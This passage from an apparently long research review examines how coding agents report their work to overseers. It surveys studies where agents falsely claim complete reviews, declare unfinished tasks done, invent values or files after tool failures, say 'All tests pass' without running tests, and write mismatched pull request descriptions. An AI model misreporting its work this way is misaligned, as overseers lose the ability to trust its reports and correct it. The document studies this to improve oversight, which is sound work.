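A case from Django, a framework for building websites, falls between the two. The agent had changed how Django starts psql, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases, and wrote two scripts to test the change. One, fake_psql.py, stood in for psql and printed the settings it received, including the password variable. The other, e2e_check.py, made Django launch fake_psql.py once without a password and once with one. In its report, the agent mentioned that it had used a fake psql for an end-to-end test and had inspected the settings passed to it.

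The question was which scripts the agent had created and what each one did. The observer answered correctly all three times from the full context but could not answer from the reports. A programmer could understand everything the report said about the test and might be satisfied with it, but someone who wanted to rerun the test, or check that it covered the case without a password, would need more information.

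Two people examined 195 of the facts that the observer had failed to recover from the reports. For each fact, they judged whether the report mentioned it and, if so, whether it gave enough detail to answer the question. The table shows their judgements, weighted to represent all the lost facts.

| How the fact appeared in the report | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned, with too little detail to answer the question | 55.4% | 59.2% |
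| Not mentioned | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Explained well enough, though the observer missed it | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Uncertain | 0% | 3.4% |

Thin mentions are the largest group for both annotators, but they may not be a majority, because both intervals extend below 50%. They are still common enough to make a simpler test unreliable if it only checks whether a report mentions each important event.

Xu and colleagues then tried to repair 99 of these thin mentions. Adding another brief mention of the fact to the report made no difference. Three observer models averaged 36.7% without it and 36.5% with it, which is partly to be expected because the reports already mentioned these facts. Adding evidence from the record raised the average to 55.4%. That gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers could see the question and reference answer when they chose the evidence, and some passages nearly copied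 the answer. Without the 11 most similar passages, evidence beat a mention by about 14 points instead of 19.

### Saying more in the same space

Reports have to leave things out, because an agent that included everything would give its overseer 167,000 characters to read. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether reports could convey more without getting longer. At 129 checkpoints, a model with the full context rewrote the agent's reports, keeping their total length about the same. It produced two versions, an ordinary rewrite and one that prioritized the kinds of fact that reports most often lost.

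| Reports | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% |
| Ordinary rewrite | 75.5% |
| Rewrite that targeted commonly lost facts | 75.7% |

These percentages come from a different selection of checkpoints and a different way of averaging, so they can't be compared with the 52.0% in the main result. Both rewrites recovered about eight points more than the originals, so the original reports could have conveyed more at the same length. The targeting made no detectable difference.

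It did help in another experiment, where a model left the original reports alone and added a summary. An ordinary progress summary barely changed the share of questions answered, from 51.2% to 51.8%. A summary with a fixed structure raised it to 59.7%, and a targeted one to 68.6%, but the targeted summaries were more than three times as long as the ordinary ones. When the researchers cut the two kinds of summary to nearly equal lengths, the advantage of targeting was only about 2.4 points.

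### Objections to the CTXGAP figures

A model wrote the questions, and some of them ask for details that few overseers would want, such as the exact name of a file. Such questions explain only part of the gap. In two other checks that used models to sort questions, the gap was still 36.9 points among the 74 questions that two models both labeled as not depending on an exact name or value, and 36.1 points among the 125 that both labeled as relevant to a supervisor's decisions. Both models' labels may still be a poor guide to what supervisors need.

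One model extracted the facts, wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers, which could also have distorted the result. Xu and colleagues repeated the whole measurement on the same 37 records with a model from DeepSeek and found a gap of 39.8 points. Two people graded a sample of the answers, and their scores gave nearly the same gap as the grading model's. When the agents ran in three different software environments, the gaps ranged from 39 to 49 points on 12 tasks.

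The sample is less satisfactory because the 37 tasks were not chosen at random from the 76 the researchers had collected, and the hardest tasks were underrepresented. The other 39 tasks had a larger gap, 46.2 points, so the headline figure may be somewhat low. All the tasks were also repairs to Python software under the same four instructions.

In a simulation, a model acting as supervisor was 18.9 percentage points more likely to change its next instruction after learning a fact missing from the reports than after being reminded of one it already knew. But in a small manual check, only one of seven new instructions explicitly addressed the missing fact. The study involved no human supervisors. It measures what information reaches a reader, but doesn't establish whether the missing information would improve anyone's decisions.

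### Clear reports that are false

CTXGAP also cannot reliably detect false statements, because its questions come from the record. For example, the agent falsely told the shop owner that it had tested in Firefox. The record contains no such test, so no question would expose the claim. Catching it requires starting from the report.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The agent had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. The tests had passed and any reader could understand "Done", but the report was false. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions.

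Controlled experiments make such claims easier to measure because the researchers know what the agent should have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files. The five assignments included checking mathematical proofs, planning a software team's work from its backlog and looking for security problems in a billing service. Every collection fitted in the models' context windows. The researchers asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review, and their instructions didn't pressure it to claim more than it had done.

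The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line found only in that file had entered the agent's context, whether the agent opened the file or a search returned the line. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. A judge model then compared the report with the list of files:

- In 53% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything.
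- In 27%, it did not disclose that the review was incomplete.
- In 20%, it admitted the gap.

Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading. Jiang and colleagues tested three of the same models in their study of intelligibility, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Reports with an information gap (Jiang and colleagues) | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report (Smyth and colleagues) |
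|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20% | 95% |

The order reverses, so the model whose reports were easiest to interpret was also the most likely to mislead about an incomplete review. Three models are too few to show that clarity and honesty conflict, and the studies used different tasks and software. But a developer who chooses a model for its clear reports cannot assume that they will also be accurate.

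The false claims hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users at least knew that defects might remain.

Delegating to subagents improved the work more than the reporting. When six of the models were required to use subagents, they more often touched every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher than when they had to do all the work themselves. This may be because an agent that relies on its subagents' reports doesn't know which files they skipped, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

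These rates are high partly by design. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false claims, so the researchers used larger ones in which the evidence for a defect was spread across several files. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found much less overclaiming on small coding jobs. Each job offered a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. Most of the 14 agent configurations never reported the shortcut as a finished job in 12 attempts, and the worst two did so twice. Agents may report small jobs more honestly, or they may finish them more often and have less to misreport.

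A model with access to the record can find many false claims that an overseer would miss. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the record and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of those that human annotators had marked. Their detector, which has the same model check for specific kinds of error, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of a program, found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. A detector like this cannot replace a test of intelligibility, because it reads the agent's work.

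### Progress reports during a task

Overseers also rely on reports before a task is finished, to decide whether to wait or step in. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) reduced each such report to one of four simple labels, defined in the agents' instructions: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. Agents solved simulated customers' telephone and internet problems and had to end each message with one of these labels. Software replayed each conversation to find out which stage the task had reached. It could not distinguish the first two stages, so either of the first two labels counted as correct before the agent acted.

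Four of the 11 models that did the full set of tasks almost always left the label out. The table shows how often some of the others chose the right label.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

(GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often wrapped their messages in a data format that the scoring program rejected. Their figures ignore the wrapping.)

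Reports from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 would mislead an overseer in the middle of a task, usually by naming a stage the model had already passed. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes in the middle but often described a finished task as unfinished. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did worst at the end, where their wrong labels always understated progress. Some of these errors may be reasonable caution. The models often waited for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved before they reported "completed", whereas the scoring program checked only the state of the system.

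Agents also falsely claimed to have completed tasks. In one run, the goal was an internet speed of at least 200 megabits per second, but the agent measured 27.5 and declared the task done.

Wang and colleagues built a second test from scripted conversations, which let them control the circumstances of each report. When they withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6% to 64%. The agents may have used "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves, but an overseer would reasonably take it to mean that the work was finished.

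### Disclosure when a tool fails

Agents also have to report when something prevents them from doing the work. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models tasks that a broken tool or missing file made impossible to complete as requested. When agents could not open the file they were supposed to read, the share of reports that did not mention the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. Some agents made up a file and presented it as the one the user had asked for. All of these models are more than a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

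Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, investigated when agents misreport a failed tool call. In one example, a user asks for a bank account balance, and the tool returns "#Zx!!" instead of a number. An honest agent reports that the value was unreadable. A dishonest one might invent a balance of $4,182.30, or decline by falsely claiming that it has no access to account balances. The researchers counted both responses as dishonest, whatever the model's intention.

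Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, gave dishonest responses in 14.1% of 688 cases. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed, from zero when the tool returned an explicit error to 45% when it reported success but had blacked out the value. This suggests that the model could describe a failure accurately but often did not recognise one unless the tool reported it.

Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Dishonest responses fell to 0.9%. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse. The status was correct more than 99% of the time, whereas GPT-5.5 had chosen the wrong progress label for most partly finished tasks. Judging a single result that has just arrived is probably easier than keeping track of a whole task, so a short status line may work best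 when it concerns one specific step.

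## Records of real coding sessions

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks. Logs from developers who use agents in their own projects show what agents report when someone depends on the work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of such logs. Contributors install a program that records their messages, the agent's messages and every tool call. The collection now has almost 18,000 sessions, and several studies of agents' reports use it.

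### A plan, a log and a report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analyzed an early release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. A session can leave three records: a plan and a report, both written by the agent, and a log of the agent's tool calls, written by the software around it. To compare them, the researchers reduced each record to a sequence of actions of six kinds, such as reading a file, writing a file or running a command.

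Their first measure is omission, the share of the agent's actions that its report does not refer to:

**omission = 1 − (actions that some claim in the report refers to / all actions in the log)**

Omission averaged 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so a report referred to about one action in eleven.

They also measured recoverability, though not in the same way as CTXGAP, which asked questions about the work. A language model read only the report and listed the kinds of action it implied. The researchers then compared this list with the log:

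**recoverability = 2 × matching actions / (actions listed + actions in the log)**

The average was 0.202, which they describe as about a fifth of the log.

Finally, they asked whether a report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. Let P be the plan, L the log and R the report. LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that two records share in the same order, even if other actions come between them, and |R| is the number of actions in the report.

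**divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|**

**repair index = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|**

Suppose the online shop's agent plans to read the checkout code, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the code but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the code and ran the tests. It skipped one of the three planned steps, so divergence is 0.33. Both reported actions appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so the repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

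The median repair index was zero in the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But the index rose as agents strayed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report drifts back toward that plan.

The formulas themselves produce part of this pattern. The repair index can be positive only when the agent has departed from the plan, because if the log contains the whole plan in order, any series of actions that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. Pairing each plan and log with a report from another session would show how much of the correlation arises this way, but the researchers do not report such a test. A positive index also doesn't prove that a report is false, because an agent might carry out every planned step, but in a different order,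 and then list the steps in the planned order.

### The check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how many claims in the reports had no support in the log. They could use simple rules to check claims that named a file or command, but they needed a language model to judge about half of the claims. By this method, 35.3% of claims were unsupported.

To test the model's judgement, they coded 99 of its claims by hand without looking at its verdicts.

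| | Model found support | Model found no support |
|---|---|---|
| Person found support | 29 | 7 |
| Person found no support | 37 | 26 |

The person and the model agreed on 55 claims, or 56%, which gives a kappa of only 0.185. The model was lenient, accepting 37 claims that the person rejected. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure, except that the true share is probably higher. The same model helped to match claims with actions, so its leniency may have made omission look slightly less common than it was.

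In one of the rejected claims about tests, an agent wrote "All tests pass" when its commands during the session had only searched the test files and never run them. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained only commands that inspect the changes.

### How much omission matters

Most of the 91% omission rate follows from the length of the reports. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so even a perfect report of that length would omit at least 55 of the 59 actions, or 93%. Recoverability has a similar limit. A reader who correctly inferred four actions from such a report would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, which is close to the actual median of 0.14. These scores therefore mainly reflect that agents summarize, as their users presumably want them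 to.

The omission score also gives every action the same weight. Only 0.3% of the tool calls looked like irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder. In a session of 59 actions, a report that left out the deletion of the customers' saved baskets would score the same as one that left out a file search.

Omission was only a weak sign that the agent's work would later need correction. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared sessions in which the developer later changed or removed the agent's code with sessions in which they didn't. After adjusting for session length and the number of actions and claims, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in the corrected sessions. With nearly 4,800 sessions, this difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to help an overseer decide which reports to check. Developers also change code for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes. An overseer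 would learn more from a measure that counted only omissions of facts that could affect a decision, such as failed tests and deletions.

### False reports that developers challenged

Another way to find bad reports is to look for users who objected to them. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. A language model found and labeled the episodes. Two people reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

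In 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent misreported its own work. Agents more often broke an explicit rule (38.3%) or misread what the developer wanted (27.0%), and an episode could fall into more than one category. In one case, a developer asked an agent to verify item by item that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten tasks were done, and the developer's next message contained an error caused by a missing database column.

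Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes when agents worked from the command line (26.7%), where developers tend to delegate broader tasks, than when they worked inside a code editor (20.4%). The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of episodes fell. However, the growth was not statistically significant within either setting, so it may partly reflect the spread of command-line agents.

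Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' examples of misreporting and selected those in which the agent, once challenged, admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported. They then classified 339 claims, placing some in more than one category.

| Problem with the claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It overstates success | 69.3% | The agent wrote that a plugin should start normally, having tested it only with a stand-in for the real service. The plugin hung when the user tried it. |
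| It misreports an observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10. |
| It gives a faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent named one component as the cause of silent audio, though its tests had not isolated the cause. |
| It credits evidence to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent called a new version of a service healthy, but the check had examined the old version. |

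In another case, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting problems, and filtered the output down to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The line shows only that Biome ran and changed nothing. A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line alongside a list of problems.

Yang and colleagues suggest that reports should put such evidence beside the claim. This would help a reader who knows Biome well, but someone who doesn't might read "No fixes applied" as "no fixes needed" and trust the false claim more. The report would therefore also have to explain what the evidence shows.

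Once a user had challenged a false claim, resolving it took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the time users spent reading and deciding what to write. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though the broken software may have annoyed them as much as the false report.

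Estimates of how common misreporting is depend heavily on how researchers look for it. Tang and colleagues' figures imply that developers challenged about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions had one. Yang and colleagues checked one report from each of a random set of sessions, whether or not the user had objected, and found misreporting in 37%. Baumann and colleagues cite a count by a team at Transluce, a research organization, in which agents oversold their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The samples and definitions differ, but developers probably leave many false claims unchallenged. Those using Claude Code interrupted it or objected on about half of their prompts, but they may still have missed some false claims or thought them too minor to mention.

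### Descriptions of pull requests

Agents also write for people who did not give them the task. A pull request asks a project to accept a set of changes, and its description is the agent's report to the reviewer. The reviewer can read the changed lines but usually not the record of what the agent read, ran or abandoned. Several studies use AIDev, which includes 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer agents may write quite differently.

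Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well 23,247 pull request descriptions by AI coding agents matched the code. The score used simple signs, such as whether a pull request that mentioned tests changed any test files. By this score, 1.7% of descriptions were inconsistent. The true share may be higher, because the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in a sample that two of the researchers labeled. Among 432 descriptions that people judged at least partly mismatched, 45% claimed changes that the code did not contain and 22% left out significant changes.

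Projects accepted 28% of the inconsistent pull requests and 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote more than half of the inconsistent pull requests and had only 3% of those accepted, so the gap may not mean that reviewers were rejecting bad descriptions. Without Copilot's pull requests, the rates are about 62% and 82%. Some of the mismatches probably come from unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look out for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it".

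Other researchers have measured how similar a description is in meaning to the work it covers. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared descriptions with commit messages, the short notes saved with each change. The median similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports consistently high similarity between agents' descriptions and their code. These scores are some evidence that the descriptions are about the right changes, but a high score doesn't rule out private labels. If an agent wrote "B-long" in both its commit messages and its description, the two would match well, but the reviewer still wouldn't know what B-long was.

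Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* that OpenAI Codex was the only one of the five agents to use headings and lists often. Its pull requests also had the highest acceptance rate, 83%, and the shortest median time to a decision, 0.02 hours (a little over a minute). The researchers suggest that a clear structure may help reviewers understand a change faster, though they acknowledge that Codex's changes may have been easier or better. A decision time that short may mean that someone had already looked at the change before the agent opened the pull request, or that nobody looked closely.

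*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review by a person. People can inspect a change without leaving a comment, but acceptance of a pull request is still weak evidence that anyone understood its description.

Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, list 11 things that reviewers need to know about a change. They argue that an agent's description is least able to settle five of them:

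- whether the change is necessary
- whether it should be split into smaller ones
- what evidence there is that it works
- whether the description matches the code
- which agent, model and prompt produced it

They propose adding a short summary that software extracts from the agent's log, with a reference to the relevant step for every item. The summary would also show whether the agent ran the project's own tests or a script it had written, which can't be determined from "All tests pass" alone. They have not yet tested the summary on reviewers.

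### Whether the reader understood

SWE-chat includes only developers who chose to publish their sessions, and it can miss sessions whose work they abandoned. A newer collection, *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), avoids both problems for one kind of agent. It contains 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agents, which publish their logs automatically when they work on public projects. It includes failed sessions and links each session to its pull request, so researchers could compare many more descriptions with the work behind them.

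A larger collection would still not show whether a reader understood a report. If the shop owner reads "K wiped" and sends the next request, the log looks the same whether they understood the message, misunderstood it or skipped it. A reply of "What is K?" would be good evidence of an information gap, but the studies of pushback did not look for such replies. Tang and colleagues included only corrections and complaints, and Baumann and colleagues sorted pushback into corrections, rejections and reports of failure.

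Researchers could search existing logs for these questions. They could also give a reader model the user's messages and the agent's earlier reports from those logs, then test the next report as Jiang and colleagues did. Unlike the scripted requester in that study, the users in these logs could ask what a name meant and sometimes get an answer.

To find out what people understood, researchers have to ask them, either in interviews or with test questions. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who built a website with a coding agent did better on the initial task than people without one, but worse on questions about their own code. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) combines a record of what developers did with two follow-up questions about their process and their solution. Both studies test understanding of the work rather than of the agent's report. To test understanding of a report, researchers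 could ask developers, right after they read it, what the agent had changed and what remained to be done, and then compare their answers with the log.

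## Measurements of dense wording and the effect of length penalties

A reader who struggles with a report may lack information or may have trouble with the wording. Suppose the shop owner's agent had written, "The session cookie expiry mismatch the payment page triggers logs out card customers." This sentence contains no private labels, and the owner could look up "session cookie," but they may have to read it twice to find the main verb. "Cause was F2" is short and grammatically simple, but the owner can't learn what F2 is by rereading it.

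*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly distinguishes the legibility of the reasoning that models write before they answer from its coverage. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed.

People who work with coding agents have nicknamed the agents' dense style "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as compact technical vocabulary, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", used in very concise statements about complicated relationships. Deng, who built a translator for it, notes that the terms already exist in technical fields and that readers can get used to the style. However, familiarity with the style doesn't help readers understand a label that an agent has just coined.

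### Features that make sentences hard to read

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted features that psychologists of language had already linked to reading difficulty. (The first author is Thomas Hikaru Clark, not Herbert Clark, who studied common ground.) Their examples come from models' replies.

| Feature | Example | Why it can slow a reader |
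|---|---|---|
| Three or more nouns in a stack | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together. |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader may take the word for a noun and have to revise. |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use whether a subject is alive to work out the sentence, and a mismatch can make them reanalyze it. |
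| Object relative clause without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks where the clause begins. |
| Long dependency | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | The reader has to keep "cat" in mind until "is" arrives. |
| Rare word pairs | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | People take longer to read words they could not predict. |

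Claude Opus 5 used the last sentence four times in one coding conversation. Programmers call a failing test "red", so the sentence presumably means that the new tests failed on the old code, as they should if they detect the bugs.

Most of these features save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it on the calendar", and "this asymmetry bites" is shorter than "this asymmetry causes a problem". A noun stack also omits the words that would show how the nouns relate, which can make it ambiguous, as in the well-known newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim".

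Wording can matter a lot even when the subject is difficult. Clark and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Eric Martínez and others, who concluded that poor writing, rather than specialized concepts, makes legal language hard to process.

But a high count of these features is only a rough guide to how hard a text is, because not every instance is hard to read. "Activities they care about" counts as an object relative without "that", though it is everyday English, and the nouns counted as verbs include "mirrors" and "pooling". Clark and colleagues acknowledge that object relatives cause less trouble when they are common or when it is clear which noun is alive.

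### Comparing models with people and with paraphrases

The researchers collected text from 14 models. Nine were large and recent: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families, including two base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

In the chat setting, 12 of the models each discussed ten everyday topics, such as moving to a new city, with a simulated user. In the coding setting, the nine large models each looked for bugs in five real software projects and fixed the ones they were confident about. All 14 models wrote essays for school assignments.

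The coding setting is the closest to an agent's report. The simulated user played a developer who owned the project but did not know every part of the code, and who saw only what the model wrote, not its tool calls. Clark and colleagues analyzed only the model's last message after each stretch of work, which was in effect a report.

Before counting, the study replaced every file path and code identifier with a placeholder and ignored any word pair that contained one. This stops unusual identifiers from distorting the counts. An unexplained label like crn_hierbm25_L would therefore add nothing to the count of rare pairs, so the study measures wording almost separately from missing information.

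The human comparison texts were film and television subtitles for chat, posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for coding, and high-scoring essays by American school students. Dependencies were compared between sentences of similar length, since long sentences naturally have longer dependencies.

The models' writing could differ from people's because the topics were different. To hold the meaning roughly constant, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English. "Calendar it" might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had probably chosen it over another way of saying the same thing.

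Translation alone doesn't explain the large models' results. Rare word pairs became much less common in the large models' text after translation, but the change was small or absent for the small models (the Llama models and the Olmo base model). This only partly answers the objection that translation programs favor common phrasing and so would also remove rare expressions from text written by people. Putting the student essays through the same translation would test that more directly.

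### Which models write densely

The large models generally used more of the difficult features than the paraphrases did, especially in chat and coding.

| Feature | Large models' chat and coding, compared with paraphrases | Large models' essays, compared with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | More, for almost every model | More, but by less |
| Nouns as verbs | Mostly more | Mostly more, but by less |
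| Inanimate subjects, and object relatives without "that" | Mostly more | Mostly more |
| Noun stacks | Mostly more | A clear difference for only two models |
| Dependencies | Mostly longer | Equal or slightly shorter |

Object relatives that keep the word "that" were less common in the originals than in the paraphrases, which fits a tendency to drop optional words. Clark and colleagues suggest that the essays differ less because each answered a single prompt, while long exchanges may encourage compression. That would matter for agents that work for hours, but the essays and conversations also differ in subject and form. Counting the features turn by turn within each conversation would test the explanation better.

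The comparison with people is weaker. All nine large models used more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects than people did, but the only people compared on these two features were the students, whose essays are the setting least like an agent's report. In conversation, most of the models also had longer dependencies, more noun stacks and more object relatives without "that" than film subtitles, but film dialogue is probably simpler than most people's written advice about renting or buying a home.

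Within the Olmo family, the differences from the paraphrases were smallest for the base model, larger for Olmo Instruct (a chat model), and largest for Olmo Think (which reasons before it answers). Olmo Think's differences were as large as those of the much bigger models, so model size alone does not explain dense wording.

Newer models are not always denser. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across the three settings, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. Non-overlap is a strict test, so some of the other differences may also be real. The digital marketing agency Graphite found a similar change in the two models' word choice. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Graphite's measure of the difference from human word use fell from 0.064 to 0.052. Graphite still found 2,548 words,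 phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people, and text that sounds more human is not necessarily easier to read.

Clark and colleagues did not time anyone reading these texts or test what readers understood. The evidence that the features slow people down comes from experiments with other sentences, so Opus 5.5 has been shown to improve only on the counts of those features. The counts also don't show whether Opus 5.5 leaves fewer labels unexplained, and Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

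### Training a small model with a length penalty

Clark and colleagues suspect that dense wording comes from training in which a program checks the answer and no person has to understand it. If the training also penalizes long answers, it pushes the model to use fewer words, and nothing stops this before the text becomes hard to read. They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

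The model received a structured description of an event and had to express it in one sentence. For example, the event might be "mail", with "he" as the agent, "a book" as the thing mailed and "the kids" as the recipients. Both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are correct. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries each task many times and becomes more likely to repeat attempts that earn a high reward:

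**reward = correct × well formed − λ × length**

The first two terms are 1 or 0, length is in tokens, and λ (lambda) is the length penalty, which works like the per-token penalty in the earlier example of "R07" and its description. If λ is 0.01 and the two sentences take 7 and 8 tokens, they score 0.93 and 0.92.

Even a difference of 0.01 can matter, because the training method compares each attempt with the average of 16 attempts at the same task. When all 16 are correct, their scores differ only because of length.

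A second setting, β (beta), penalizes the model for drifting away from the way it wrote before training. When two sentences are equally correct and one is Δ tokens shorter, the ideal result of training is:

**ln(new odds of the short version) = ln(old odds) + λΔ / β**

Suppose the model originally chose each version half the time, the short version saves one token, and β is 0.04, the value the researchers used. The short version's share would rise to 56% with λ at 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1. If β is zero, the formula doesn't limit the preference for the short version, which can keep growing as long as training continues.

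With the drift penalty, the model's preference for short versions rose gradually as the length penalty λ increased. Without the drift penalty, every run with any length penalty ended with a near-total preference for short versions. The model left out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on, such as "the book (that) the professor wrote". People, by contrast, are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. When both penalties were zero, the preference for short versions ranged from 0% to 100% between runs, so the consistent preference came from the length penalty.

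The researchers then tested six constructions that had not appeared in training.

| Shorter version | Longer version | Did the length penalty increase the preference for the shorter version? |
|---|---|---|
| "was sure the door was locked" | "was sure that the door was locked" | Yes |
| "so we could follow along" | "so that we could follow along" | Yes |
| "the old house's roof" | "the roof of the old house" | Only without the drift penalty |
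| "ate all the cookies" | "ate all of the cookies" | No room to increase, since the model already preferred it |
| "a falling branch hit it" | "it was hit by a falling branch" | No |
| "left early to catch the train" | "left early in order to catch the train" | No |

The model had learned to omit "that" in new places, but it kept "in order", so it had not learned a general rule to save tokens.

### How far this explains current models

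The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely, but not that this happened to Claude Opus 5. The short versions in the experiment, such as "the old house's roof", are also easy to read, and the training did not target noun stacks, nouns used as verbs or rare word pairs. Clark and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and acknowledge that they could not study the large models during training.

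Some features of the experiment resemble real training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the training of the Olmo models, reports leaving out the drift penalty and describes this as common practice. Length penalties are also common. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, calls them a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a version that scores each correct response by its length relative to the model's other correct responses to the same prompt, much as the toy task does.

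Developers have good reasons to use length penalties. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers grew rapidly without one because longer answers earned more reward. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the best penalty cut a small model's average reasoning from 9,988 tokens to 4,367, while its average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. Accuracy and length do not show whether the text also became harder to read. Many of these penalties apply to the model's reasoning, and a habit of compression there might or might not carry over to the report.

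The Olmo models are the best available check on whether explicit pressure to be brief causes dense wording, because their developers published how they trained them. The results don't fit that explanation neatly. To make Olmo Instruct concise, the developers limited how much longer the preferred answers in its training data could be than the rejected ones. For Olmo Think, they tried a length-control reward but did not find it useful. If such pressure caused dense wording, Olmo Instruct should be the densest, but Olmo Think's wording differed more from the paraphrases.

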